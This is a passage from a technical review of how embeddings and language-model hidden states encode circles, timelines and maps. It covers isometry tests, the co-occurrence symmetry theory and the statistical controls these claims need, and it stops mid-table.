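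The claim about the spiral comes closest to a recovery test, because the order of the powers of ten is known. Gong could have tested the order with a rank correlation between position along the curve and size, but judged the pattern by eye. Even a perfect order could simply reflect the length of the numbers, since each power of ten is one zero longer than the last. The curvature may also come from the method, since methods based on random walks can turn a straight strip into a curve, as the parabola from the rolled sheet shows.

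Gong used the same kind of visual judgment to rank twelve embedding models and reports a "catastrophic collapse" for EmbeddingGemma-300M. The blog post *Beyond Massive Text Embedding Benchmarks (MTEB)* tested that model both with and without the task prefix that its developers prescribe, and repeated UMAP with 25 random starts. Gong reports neither check, so the collapse could come from the way the model received its input.

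### Maps of places, and the controls they need

No one appears to have published a map of places made by applying Isomap, UMAP or PHATE to text embeddings and scored it against the true positions. The closest claim is a comment by the forum user henry, who says that experiments with embedding models produced maps of biomes and country borders but gives no method or score. The maps in henry's post, *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth*, come from asking chat models whether each pair of coordinates is on land or water, so they show the models' answers rather than the geometry of their embeddings.

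Some published pictures are similar but test something else. *Placepedia* (2020) used t-SNE to flatten city vectors learned from text. Judged by eye, cities on the same continent ended up close together, but this concerns continents rather than positions. *Chatmap* (2023) averaged GloVe vectors for descriptions of locations, reduced them to two numbers with UMAP and used these to colour a real map. The colours separated tourist areas from business and residential ones, so the vectors reflected what kind of place each location was. Schmidt (2020), in *The semantics of the U.S. street map*, used UMAP on American street names, but learned their vectors from the road network instead of from prose.

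Before running the missing test, researchers should measure how well the method recovers a map that is certainly there. They can place the same cities on a globe, rotate the three coordinates into a space with as many dimensions as the embeddings, add noise, and run every step unchanged. The resulting score is a realistic maximum for the test.

Isomap, UMAP and PHATE all begin with lists of each point's nearest neighbours. On a globe of radius 1 in 768 dimensions, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per dimension adds about 3.8 to the squared distance between any two cities. Most of this is the same for every pair, but it varies by about 0.2, which is the true squared distance between cities about 2,800 km apart, so the lists would be full of errors. PCA would easily find the globe in 1,000 evenly spread cities, because the variance along each of the globe's three dimensions is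 more than 100 times the noise variance in any one direction. In real embeddings, though, its first components might capture language or fame.

Shuffling the true coordinates among the cities gives the score to expect by chance, provided the researcher chooses the settings again for each shuffle. With 50 cities, the best of 54 unrelated maps would typically reach a bidimensional $r$ of about 0.3, while a single map would average 0.13. Maps from the same method resemble one another, so picking the best would inflate the score less than this, by an amount the shuffles measure. Reporting the full range of scores across settings and random starts, instead of only the best, avoids this inflation.

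Shuffling the labels isn't enough to test patterns without a known answer, such as Gong's branches, because it doesn't change the shape of the picture. The researcher can instead shuffle the values in each dimension of the embeddings separately across words, which keeps the spread of every dimension but destroys the relations between words. If PHATE still produces branches, they come from the method.

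## Testing whether distances along a curve of embeddings match real distances

Researchers can compare embeddings with a calendar without flattening them, by measuring lengths along the curve on which the embeddings lie and checking whether those lengths are proportional to the time between the dates. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley worked out when the two should be proportional, then tested the idea on colours, dates and years.

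### Order, topology and distance

A rubber band printed with the days of the year can be stretched or cut. Stretching the part from July to December keeps the days in the same order and the band a loop, but makes the distances between days wrong. Cutting the band at New Year keeps the days in order from January to December, but 31 December is no longer next to 1 January.

Embeddings can go wrong in the same ways, so researchers need to state which property a recovery test checks. The order is right if the items appear in the correct sequence along the curve. The topology is right if the curve has the right connections, such as a closed loop for dates of the year and an open curve for years, however much it bends or stretches. The distances are right if equal gaps in time correspond to equal lengths along the curve. Mathematicians call a match of distances an isometry. Here the distances only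 need to match up to a constant scale factor, because embeddings have no natural unit of length.

### The two hypotheses

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set of values $\mathcal{Z}$ with a distance $d$ between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the values run from 1900 to 1999 and $d(x,y) = |x-y|$. For dates, the distance is $\min(|x-y|,\ 365-|x-y|)$, so 31 December is one day from 1 January. For colours, the value is the angle on the colour wheel, which also wraps around.

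The theory treats an embedding as a sum of vectors, one for each feature of the text. It deals with one vector at a time, scaled to length one. The vector $\phi(z)$ is this scaled vector when the feature has the value $z$.

Hypothesis 1 is that $\phi$ is continuous and one-to-one, so a small change in the date moves the vector only slightly, and no two dates share a vector. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the vectors then have the same topology as the values. Dates must therefore form a loop and years an open curve, but both can be bent and stretched by any amount.

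Hypothesis 2 adds distance. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance between the values, and it falls as that distance grows:

$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z')) = g\bigl(d(z,z')^2\bigr) \quad \text{whenever } d(z,z') \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ is a smooth function with $g'(0) < 0$. The hypothesis doesn't say what $g$ is, but it has to be the same function along the whole curve. If two years a decade apart had a cosine of 0.99 around 1905 and 0.90 around 1985, no $g$ would fit. For gaps larger than $\epsilon$, the hypothesis allows the cosine to do anything.

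### Why path lengths agree

Let $\eta$ be a path through the values, such as the days from March to August, and let $\gamma$ be the corresponding path through the vectors. Modell and colleagues prove that if both hypotheses hold, the lengths of the two paths differ only by a constant factor:

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta)$$

The proof starts with short steps. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is $2 - 2\cos$. A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so $g(0) = 1$. For two values a small distance $d$ apart,

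$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2g(0) - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Taking the square root shows that a short step of length $d$ becomes a step about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long. The error in each step is at most a constant times $d^2$. If we cut a path of length $\ell$ into $n$ equal steps, the total error is at most that constant times $n(\ell/n)^2 = \ell^2/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The factor therefore holds for paths of any length, even though Hypothesis 2 covers only short gaps.

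Suppose a model placed the dates evenly around a perfect circle of radius one. Dates $d$ days apart would then be at an angle of $\theta = 2\pi d/365$. For small angles, $1 - \cos\theta \approx \theta^2/2$, an expansion that *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses to show that cosine, straight-line and arc distances agree for nearby points. This gives

$$g(d^2) \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{365}\right)^2 d^2$$

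so $g'(0) \approx -0.000148$, and the factor $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ is $2\pi/365$, or about 0.0172 per day. A full year has a path length of $2\pi$, or 6.28.

| Days apart | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0172 | 0.0172 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 91 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 182.5 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.14 |

If the days of the year are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between dates up to a month apart is within about 1% of the distance along the circle. For dates half a year apart, the straight-line distance is 2, but the distance along the circle is 3.14. A test based on straight-line distances would therefore find opposite dates too close together, even though the days are spaced correctly along the circle.

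Real curves of embeddings also bend through more than two dimensions, and Modell and colleagues suggest a reason. Each layer of a language model receives the previous layer's output largely through weighted sums. If the years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would rise or fall steadily with the year, so none could be high for the 1920s but low before and after. A curve that bends into more dimensions allows sums that peak in this way. This fits Modell's later finding that weighted sums of the hidden states of Llama-2-7B can approximately separate the decades from the 1950s through the 2010s.

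### Tests on colours, dates and years

For colours and dates, Modell and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which returns 3,072 numbers per text. The dates were the bare texts "1st January" to "31st December". For each colour, they used a short prompt in which they stated the colour of an object and then asked for it. They took the colour names from a survey by the webcomic XKCD and removed pale and very bright colours, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour (such as fruits and gemstones) and some further outliers.

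The test on years used hidden states from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. A hidden state contains much more than the year, so the researchers passed each one through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Following earlier work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, they kept only the directions related to years and scaled the resulting vectors to length one.

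Before measuring distances, they reduced the text embeddings to their first few principal components. The years didn't need this step because the autoencoder had already left them with few dimensions. They then estimated lengths along each curve using shortest paths through a graph of nearest neighbours, as Isomap does.

When the vectors were ranked by path length from the average vector for 1900, Kendall's τ with the true order of the years was 0.97, so about 98 or 99 of every 100 pairs were in the right order. This is also evidence that the curve is not a closed loop. On a loop, the path length from 1900 would rise until about 1950 and then fall, which would give a τ near zero.

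A loop has no first or last item, so for dates and colours the researchers judged the shape from three-dimensional plots. Both formed rough loops. The colours ran from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red, as on a colour wheel. Ordering them by wavelength would have put red and violet at opposite ends. Some of this could come from the wording, because names like "blue green" share a word with each of their neighbours on the wheel. Removing colours named after fruits and gemstones made shared words more common among the remaining names. A shared word could also group the dates in January, but spelling can't explain why February comes next.

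Modell and colleagues then tested distances in two ways. The direct test of Hypothesis 2 plots the cosine similarity of every pair against its squared distance. To score the plot, they used a coefficient by the statistician Sourav Chatterjee. Sort the $n$ pairs by squared distance, and let $r_i$ be the rank of the $i$-th pair's cosine. Then, if there are no ties,

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |r_{i+1} - r_i|}{n^2 - 1}$$

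If the cosine depends only on distance, neighbouring pairs in the list have similar ranks and $\xi$ is close to 1. It is close to 0 if the cosine and distance are unrelated. A cosine that rose with distance would also give a high $\xi$, so the plot is needed to check that the cosine falls.

The other test checks the theorem itself, by correlating path lengths between vectors with the assumed distances between values.

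| Feature | Assumed distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Days, around the year | Pearson 0.97 |
| Colours | Angle on the colour wheel | "weakly plausible" |
| Years | $\lvert x-y \rvert$ | Evidence against isometry |
| Years | Difference in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ | Pearson 0.99, $\xi$ = 0.84 |

The Pearson correlation can be high even when distances along the curve are noticeably distorted. On a noiseless loop where each day in one half of the year takes up 1.5 times as much length as each day in the other half, path lengths would still correlate with the calendar at about 0.96. If the factor were 2, the correlation would be about 0.91. The correlation of 0.97 for dates therefore rules out severe stretching, but it doesn't show that the days are evenly spaced.

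The procedure also lets researchers make choices that improve the fit. Modell and colleagues found isometry plausible only after reducing the text embeddings to a few dimensions, and they doubt that the discarded components are just noise, since these often show clear structure. They also say researchers often have to remove false links from the neighbour graph by hand.

### Recent years take up more of the curve

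The vectors for years were in almost perfect chronological order along the curve. However, the path lengths between them did not increase linearly with the number of years separating them, because recent years were farther apart than earlier ones.

Modell and colleagues therefore replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The distance between years $a$ and $b$ becomes

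$$d(a,b) = \left|\log\frac{2019-a}{2019-b}\right|$$

On this scale, the decade from 1900 to 1910 has length $\log(119/109) \approx 0.09$, and the decade from 1989 to 1999 has length $\log(30/20) \approx 0.41$. The new scale does not change the order of the years or the topology, so only a test of distance can distinguish the two scales. With the new scale, the path lengths fell close to a straight line.

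### Choosing the distance after seeing the data

The researchers chose the logarithm after the ordinary distance had failed, and they tested it on the same vectors, which makes the test easier to pass. If they could choose any distance, the test would never fail for an open curve that doesn't cross itself. Let $h(\text{year})$ be the length of the curve from 1900 to that year. Then $|h(a) - h(b)|$ equals the path length between any two years $a$ and $b$, whatever the model has learned.

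The choice here was much narrower than that. The formula is simple, and Modell and colleagues tied its one constant to the release date instead of fitting it to the data. Even so, a correlation of 0.99 is weak support for this particular formula. Suppose the path lengths followed the logarithmic distance exactly, with one vector for each year. Other distances would still correlate with them strongly:

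| Distance tested | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Difference in $\log(2019-\text{year})$ | 1.00 |
| Difference in $\sqrt{2019-\text{year}}$ | 0.98 |
| Difference in years | 0.93 |

The plot of ordinary distances is good, direct evidence that GPT-2 stretches recent years. The evidence that the scale is exactly logarithmic or centred on 2019 is much weaker. A stronger test would fix the formula in advance and apply it to models with other release dates. If the release date matters, a scale centred on 2024 should fit a model released in 2024 better than one centred on 2019.

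Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, came close to such a test. They fixed the reference year at 2025, embedded the years 1525 to 2524 with three text embedding models and measured how well different distances predicted the cosine similarities. One was a logarithmic distance from 2025. Another was the difference in the logarithm of the year number, which is nearly the same as the ordinary distance over this range. The third was edit distance, the number of digits to change to turn one year into the other. These are the R² values:

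| Model | Log distance from 2025 | Log of year number | Edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

For all three models, the distance centred on the present did better than the nearly ordinary one. This supports the stretching, since the models were new and the researchers hadn't fitted the constant to them. But the distance centred on the present was barely better than comparing the years' digits for OpenAI's model, and worse for Google's. Years close in time usually share digits, so part of any timeline could come from spelling. Li and colleagues also used the cosine similarities of all pairs, including years centuries apart. Their moderate fits therefore don't test the theorem, which concerns path lengths and only needs cosine similarity to follow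 distance between nearby points.

### Comparing distances listed in advance

Another reply to the objection is to list several distances beforehand and let them compete on data that played no part in the fitting. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this for seven candidates, including a straight line, a circle, a half circle and separate clusters. For each candidate distance $d$, they fitted a linear projection $W$ that maps the hidden states $x$ to three dimensions, where straight-line distances should match $d$. They then measured the mismatch, or stress, on held-out points:

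$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Randomly shuffled labels gave much higher stress, so the method doesn't find a good fit in any data. But the real candidates' scores were often close, and Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the fits on 500 resampled datasets to separate them.

The test sentences were about people. In one, Anna takes a bus on the 16th of January. A circle fitted the dates best in every instruction-tuned model tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This agrees with the loop in OpenAI's embeddings.

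For events of the twentieth century, such as the day Pius X became Pope, a half circle scored highest in the instruction-tuned models that went through the resampling. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored 1.99 ($-\log S$, higher is better), compared with 1.81 for a straight line. On this half circle, equal differences in years correspond to equal distances along the arc.

That result may not conflict with the stretching of recent years in GPT-2, because none of the seven candidates stretched recent years. The logarithmic ones measured time from the start of the century, so they stretched the early years. The fitted projection can also shrink some directions more than others, which could even out an uneven curve. Adding $\log(R - \text{year})$ to the candidates, with the reference year $R$ fixed in advance, would allow a direct comparison.

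### Distances from the model's own answers

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the curve of hidden states with a second curve made from the model's answers, so they did not have to choose a distance for the concept. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and recorded the hidden state at layer 28 and the probability the model gave each day. They averaged these over questions with the same answer, then fitted one smooth curve through the hidden states and another through the probabilities.

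On the second curve, they added up small steps of Hellinger distance, which for probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q}\|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows how well path lengths on this curve correlate with path lengths and with straight-line distances between the hidden states.

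| Task | Path length | Straight-line distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Path length did better on every task, as expected from the theorem when curves bend. The weakest result, 0.89 for months, is consistent with considerable uneven stretching.

These correlations compare two parts of the same model, so they don't show that either curve matches the calendar. If both curves stretched the summer months equally, the correlation would still be perfect. Distance along the second curve is probably close to a count of steps. When the model puts most of its probability on one day, the distributions for neighbouring days hardly overlap, so every step has about the same length. The high correlations for weekdays, letters and ages would then mean that the hidden states are roughly evenly spaced too.

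Wurgaft and colleagues also moved the model's hidden states. When they moved them along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving them in a straight line between two days made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. The curve therefore matters for the model's answers on these tasks, as well as for the correlations.

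### Places

Modell and colleagues did not test places. Modell later studied places in the United States but did not compare distances, and defined a concept by its topology alone.

Tiblias and colleagues compared distances for cities, using sentences about where three people live and a question about who lives closest to whom. Straight-line distances through a globe fitted best in all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they scored 2.29, compared with 2.12 for distances along the Earth's surface. The comparison favours straight lines because their method matches distances in three dimensions, where only distances through the globe can fit exactly. The method also relies on labels, since it uses the true coordinates to find the projection.

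A test of path lengths without labels would be harder to pass for places than for years. A single function of the year can correct any uneven spacing along a curve. On a surface, rescaling latitude and longitude separately can't correct a model that stretches Europe but not the Sahara, because the two regions share many longitudes and a band of latitude can contain both crowded and empty areas. If models stretch the places people write about most, as GPT-2 stretches recent years, distances in kilometres probably wouldn't match the path lengths. Researchers would then need to choose a new distance, perhaps one based on how often texts mention each region, and test it on places they hadn't used to choose it.

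## Why word co-occurrence produces circles, timelines and maps

Standard word-vector methods rarely recovered a map from Avery and colleagues' artificial texts unless nearby cities occurred together more often than distant ones. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove why word embeddings behave this way. They also derive that months form a loop, years a bent curve and places a curved sheet, and argue that the same statistics shape the vectors in language models.

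### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the share of a text that consists of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the share of nearby word pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$. If two words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix $M$ measures the departure from this:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

For most pairs, $M$ is close to an older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$.

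| How often two words occur together | $M$ | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| Half as often as by chance | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| As often as by chance | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ten times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that Word2Vec implicitly factors the PMI matrix. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) points out that many of this matrix's entries are infinite, which makes further mathematical analysis difficult. $M$ avoids this problem because its entries stay between −2 and 2.

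In earlier work, Karkada and others showed that training Word2Vec is approximately the same as looking for vectors whose dot products match $M$. With one word vector in each row of $W$, the training minimises

$$\|WW^\top - M\|_F^2$$

The solution uses the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Classical multidimensional scaling ends with the same step, applied to the matrix $B$ instead of $M$. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot products between the month vectors equal the entries in the 12-by-12 block of $M$ for the months, so this block determines the shape the month vectors form.

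### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume "translation symmetry", which means that how far two words exceed chance depends only on the distance between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Under this assumption, January and February would co-occur more often than chance by the same factor as November and December. The entries of $M$ also depend only on distance, through a function $C$. The months don't have to be equally common, because $P_iP_j$ accounts for their frequencies.

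Take the four seasons, and suppose $M$ has an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. So is (0, 1, 0, −1), with the same eigenvalue. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.2. The remaining eigenvector is the same for all seasons and disappears when we subtract the average. Scaling the others to length one and multiplying by the square roots of their eigenvalues gives the coordinates:

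| Season | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

In the first two coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in the right order.

The same works for twelve months. Try the pattern $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$, where $j$ is the number of the month and $k$ a whole number. Multiplying it by $M$ adds up the values of all months, each weighted by its distance $a$ from month $j$:

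$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+a)}{12} = \left(\sum_a C(a)\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{12}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}$$

The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same for $a$ months ahead and $a$ months back. The pattern comes out unchanged except for the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue. Together they put month $j$ at

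$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\,\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi kj}{12}\right)$$

For $k = 1$, consecutive months are 30 degrees apart on a circle. For $k = 2$, the months go around the circle twice, so January and July are at the same point.

Symmetry alone doesn't determine which circle is largest. For the months of the year, the calendar circle is largest because co-occurrence falls steadily as the gap between two months grows. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) counted which chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales, where the statistics are also roughly symmetric. The largest circle there is the circle of fifths, on which chords a fifth apart (seven semitones) are neighbours and chords one semitone apart are separated by 150 degrees.

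Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential curve describes this fall well. If $C$ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 over a distance $\sigma$, measured on a scale where the whole year has length 2, the amplitude of the $n$-th circle approaches

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

as the number of evenly spaced dates grows. At $\sigma = 1$, or half a year, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. The first circle then has about 59% of the variance, the second 16% and the third 7%. A flat plot of the two strongest components therefore shows a circle. Adding a third component makes the circle rise and fall twice on each lap, like the edge of a Pringle crisp, as the third column does for the seasons. The higher terms add finer ripples.

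### Years and places

Years don't wrap around, so those at either end of the timeline have neighbours on only one side and the matrix isn't circulant. With the exponential curve, Karkada and colleagues can still solve the problem exactly. The components are again waves, but they don't fit a whole number of cycles into the timeline. If the timeline runs from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, the odd-numbered components have the form $\sin(kx)$, where $k$ solves

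$$\tan k = -\sigma k$$

and the even-numbered ones are cosines with their average subtracted. At $\sigma = 1$, the first component is $\sin(2.03x)$, which stops rising before the end of the timeline. For the years 1900 to 2020, it would peak around 2006 and give 2020 the same value as 1993. The second component separates these two years, and plotting one component against the other gives a horseshoe. So the statistics of ordinary text can produce the kind of curve that would cause a straight seed axis to fail.

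For places on an evenly spaced grid, the components are waves across the map, starting with the most gradual. On a grid with edges, Karkada and colleagues' calculations reproduce the middle of the map well but distort the edges. Real places are unevenly spaced, so their components have no simple formula and a computer has to find the eigenvectors.

Storan and colleagues work out the case of points spread evenly over the surface of a whole globe. If co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two points, the components come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. The group of three consists of the coordinates $x$, $y$ and $z$, which the probe in *There is a globe in your LLM* also predicted.

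### Why a linear probe can read the coordinates

A linear probe can read the coordinates because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a loop that we cut open and number from −1 to 1, the best approximation is the Fourier series

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin\pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right)$$

If the probe has only the first $R$ frequencies, it stops after $R$ terms. The share of variance it explains is $(6/\pi^2)(1 + 1/4 + \dots + 1/R^2)$. Each frequency takes up two components, a sine and a cosine:

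| Components available | R² |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.94 |

The unexplained share shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of components. In two dimensions, Karkada and colleagues prove that it shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{r}$. At that rate, halving the unexplained share takes four times as many components, because most waves on a map run diagonally and don't help with either coordinate. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that R² rose more slowly than rank correlation as they added components to their probes.

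The slow improvement in the table comes from the jump at the cut, the same problem as the jump in longitude at 180°. An open timeline has no such jump. At $\sigma = 1$, its first component alone explains 95% of the variance in the year, even though it puts the last years in the wrong order. A high R² for dates therefore requires very little structure if similarity falls smoothly with time.

Karkada and colleagues checked the rate on word embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020, training unpenalised probes on 60 random years at a time. The training error fell at the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose to a sharp peak when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit the training data exactly. Adding a ridge penalty removed the peak.

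### Checks on Wikipedia and Gemma models

Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with three kinds of vectors. The word embeddings come from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. EmbeddingGemma is a text embedding model with 308 million parameters. Gemma 2 2B is a language model, and the researchers used its hidden state at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The main comparisons covered the following:

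| Vectors | Months | Years | US states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia word embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EmbeddingGemma | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers first tested the assumption for months and years. The Wikipedia counts depend mainly on the gap between two months or two years, and exponential curves fit them well (for years, after adding a constant). The components of the word embeddings also have the predicted frequencies and relative sizes. This agreement is largely expected, because the researchers computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of $M$ instead of training Word2Vec, and the proof shows that symmetric counts produce these waves.

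The theory doesn't predict the absolute size of the components. It also assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove a version that allows negative eigenvalues, but it requires the statistics of the whole vocabulary, so they used the simpler version for their predictions.

The symmetry is also imperfect. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which have unusually many Wikipedia articles, and "May" is out of place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. Storan and colleagues tested the months again on a much smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. A single average for each gap between months predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87. When they kept only the uses of "may" next to a number or another month, about 16% of the total, the cosine between predicted and actual positions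 rose from 0.90 to 0.96. With the months shuffled, it was 0.35. Under exact symmetry, the two components of the main circle would have the same eigenvalue, but they had 2.17 and 1.59, so the circle is actually an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

In Gemma 2 2B, the months form a circle and the years form a rippled curve. The model reads numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 also have similar vectors. The theory doesn't cover this effect of spelling, which Li and colleagues also detected using edit distances.

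The evidence for text embedding models is thin, because Karkada and colleagues tested only one such model on 48 states and judged the match by eye. The loop of dates that Modell and colleagues found in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large is better evidence that the theory applies to these models, although they didn't compare the loop's components with the waves the theory predicts.

### Erasing the co-occurrences between months

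If the circle came only from how often months occur together, erasing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe their experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. In practice, they edited the matrix, setting $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months so that the whole block of month pairs became zero. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often each month occurs with other words.

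The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the new month vectors were close to the original co-occurrences that the researchers had erased. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the embeddings could not reproduce the edited matrix and its zeros exactly. They kept only its strongest patterns, including the seasons.

Many words besides the names of the months vary in frequency with the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Neighbouring months therefore have similar rows in the matrix, even when the entries for pairs of months are zero. Latent semantic analysis relies on the same kind of indirect association.

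Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other at any given time, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr)$$

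where $K(\Delta)$ is the average of $g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)$ over the year. The symmetry that the researchers assumed for months now follows from the model and applies to all seasonal words. An earlier hidden-variable model, in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), had used a drifting topic of discussion to explain why dot products of word vectors approximate PMI.

The model also explains why the circle is hard to erase. With $N$ seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to $N$, while the block for the months stays at 12 by 12. With 1,000 seasonal words, the block contributes only about 1% (12/1,000) of the largest seasonal eigenvalue, so deleting it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

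To test the explanation, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from a matrix containing only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. The circle reappeared. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. A few seasonal words are therefore enough to produce the circle, but the researchers had used the known order of the months to score how seasonal each word was. Randomly chosen words avoid this problem, and adding more of them also reduced the error, though more slowly.

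As a simplification, every word in the model has the same $g$. "Christmas" surely has a sharper peak than "snow", and the proof doesn't establish how much $g$ can vary between words before the symmetry breaks. Karkada and colleagues expect the same robustness for geography, where words for regional food, landscape or politics could take the place of "ski", but they ran the erasure experiment only on months.

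### Does co-occurrence between places depend on distance?

The symmetry assumption has less support for places. Karkada and colleagues reported how co-occurrence changes with distance for months and years, but not for states. They assumed $M_{ij} = 10\,e^{-d_{ij}/20}$, with $d_{ij}$ roughly in degrees, and chose both constants by eye. The eigenvectors of this assumed matrix vary slowly across the map, and so do the main components of all three kinds of vectors. For Gemma 2 2B, they left out the strongest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. The dot products also contain information about the states other than location.

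Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, measured the effect of distance directly. They used more than 500,000 *Guardian* articles from 2006 to 2015 that mention the 100 largest cities in the contiguous United States. To these they fitted a "gravity model",

$$c_{ij} \propto \frac{c_ic_j}{d_{ij}^{\,\beta}}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of articles that mention city $i$, $c_{ij}$ the number that mention both cities and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. This is the symmetry assumption with a power of distance in place of the exponential.

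The best fit on a logarithmic scale had $\beta = 0.23$, so doubling the distance reduces joint mentions by only 15%. Two cities 4,000 km apart would get 43% as many joint mentions as equally famous cities 100 km apart. The R² was 0.65, but this includes the effect of how often each city appears, so distance alone explains less. An earlier study of a different news outlet found a $\beta$ of 0.2.

The effect also depends on the subject:

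| Topic | $\beta$ | Fewer joint mentions at twice the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
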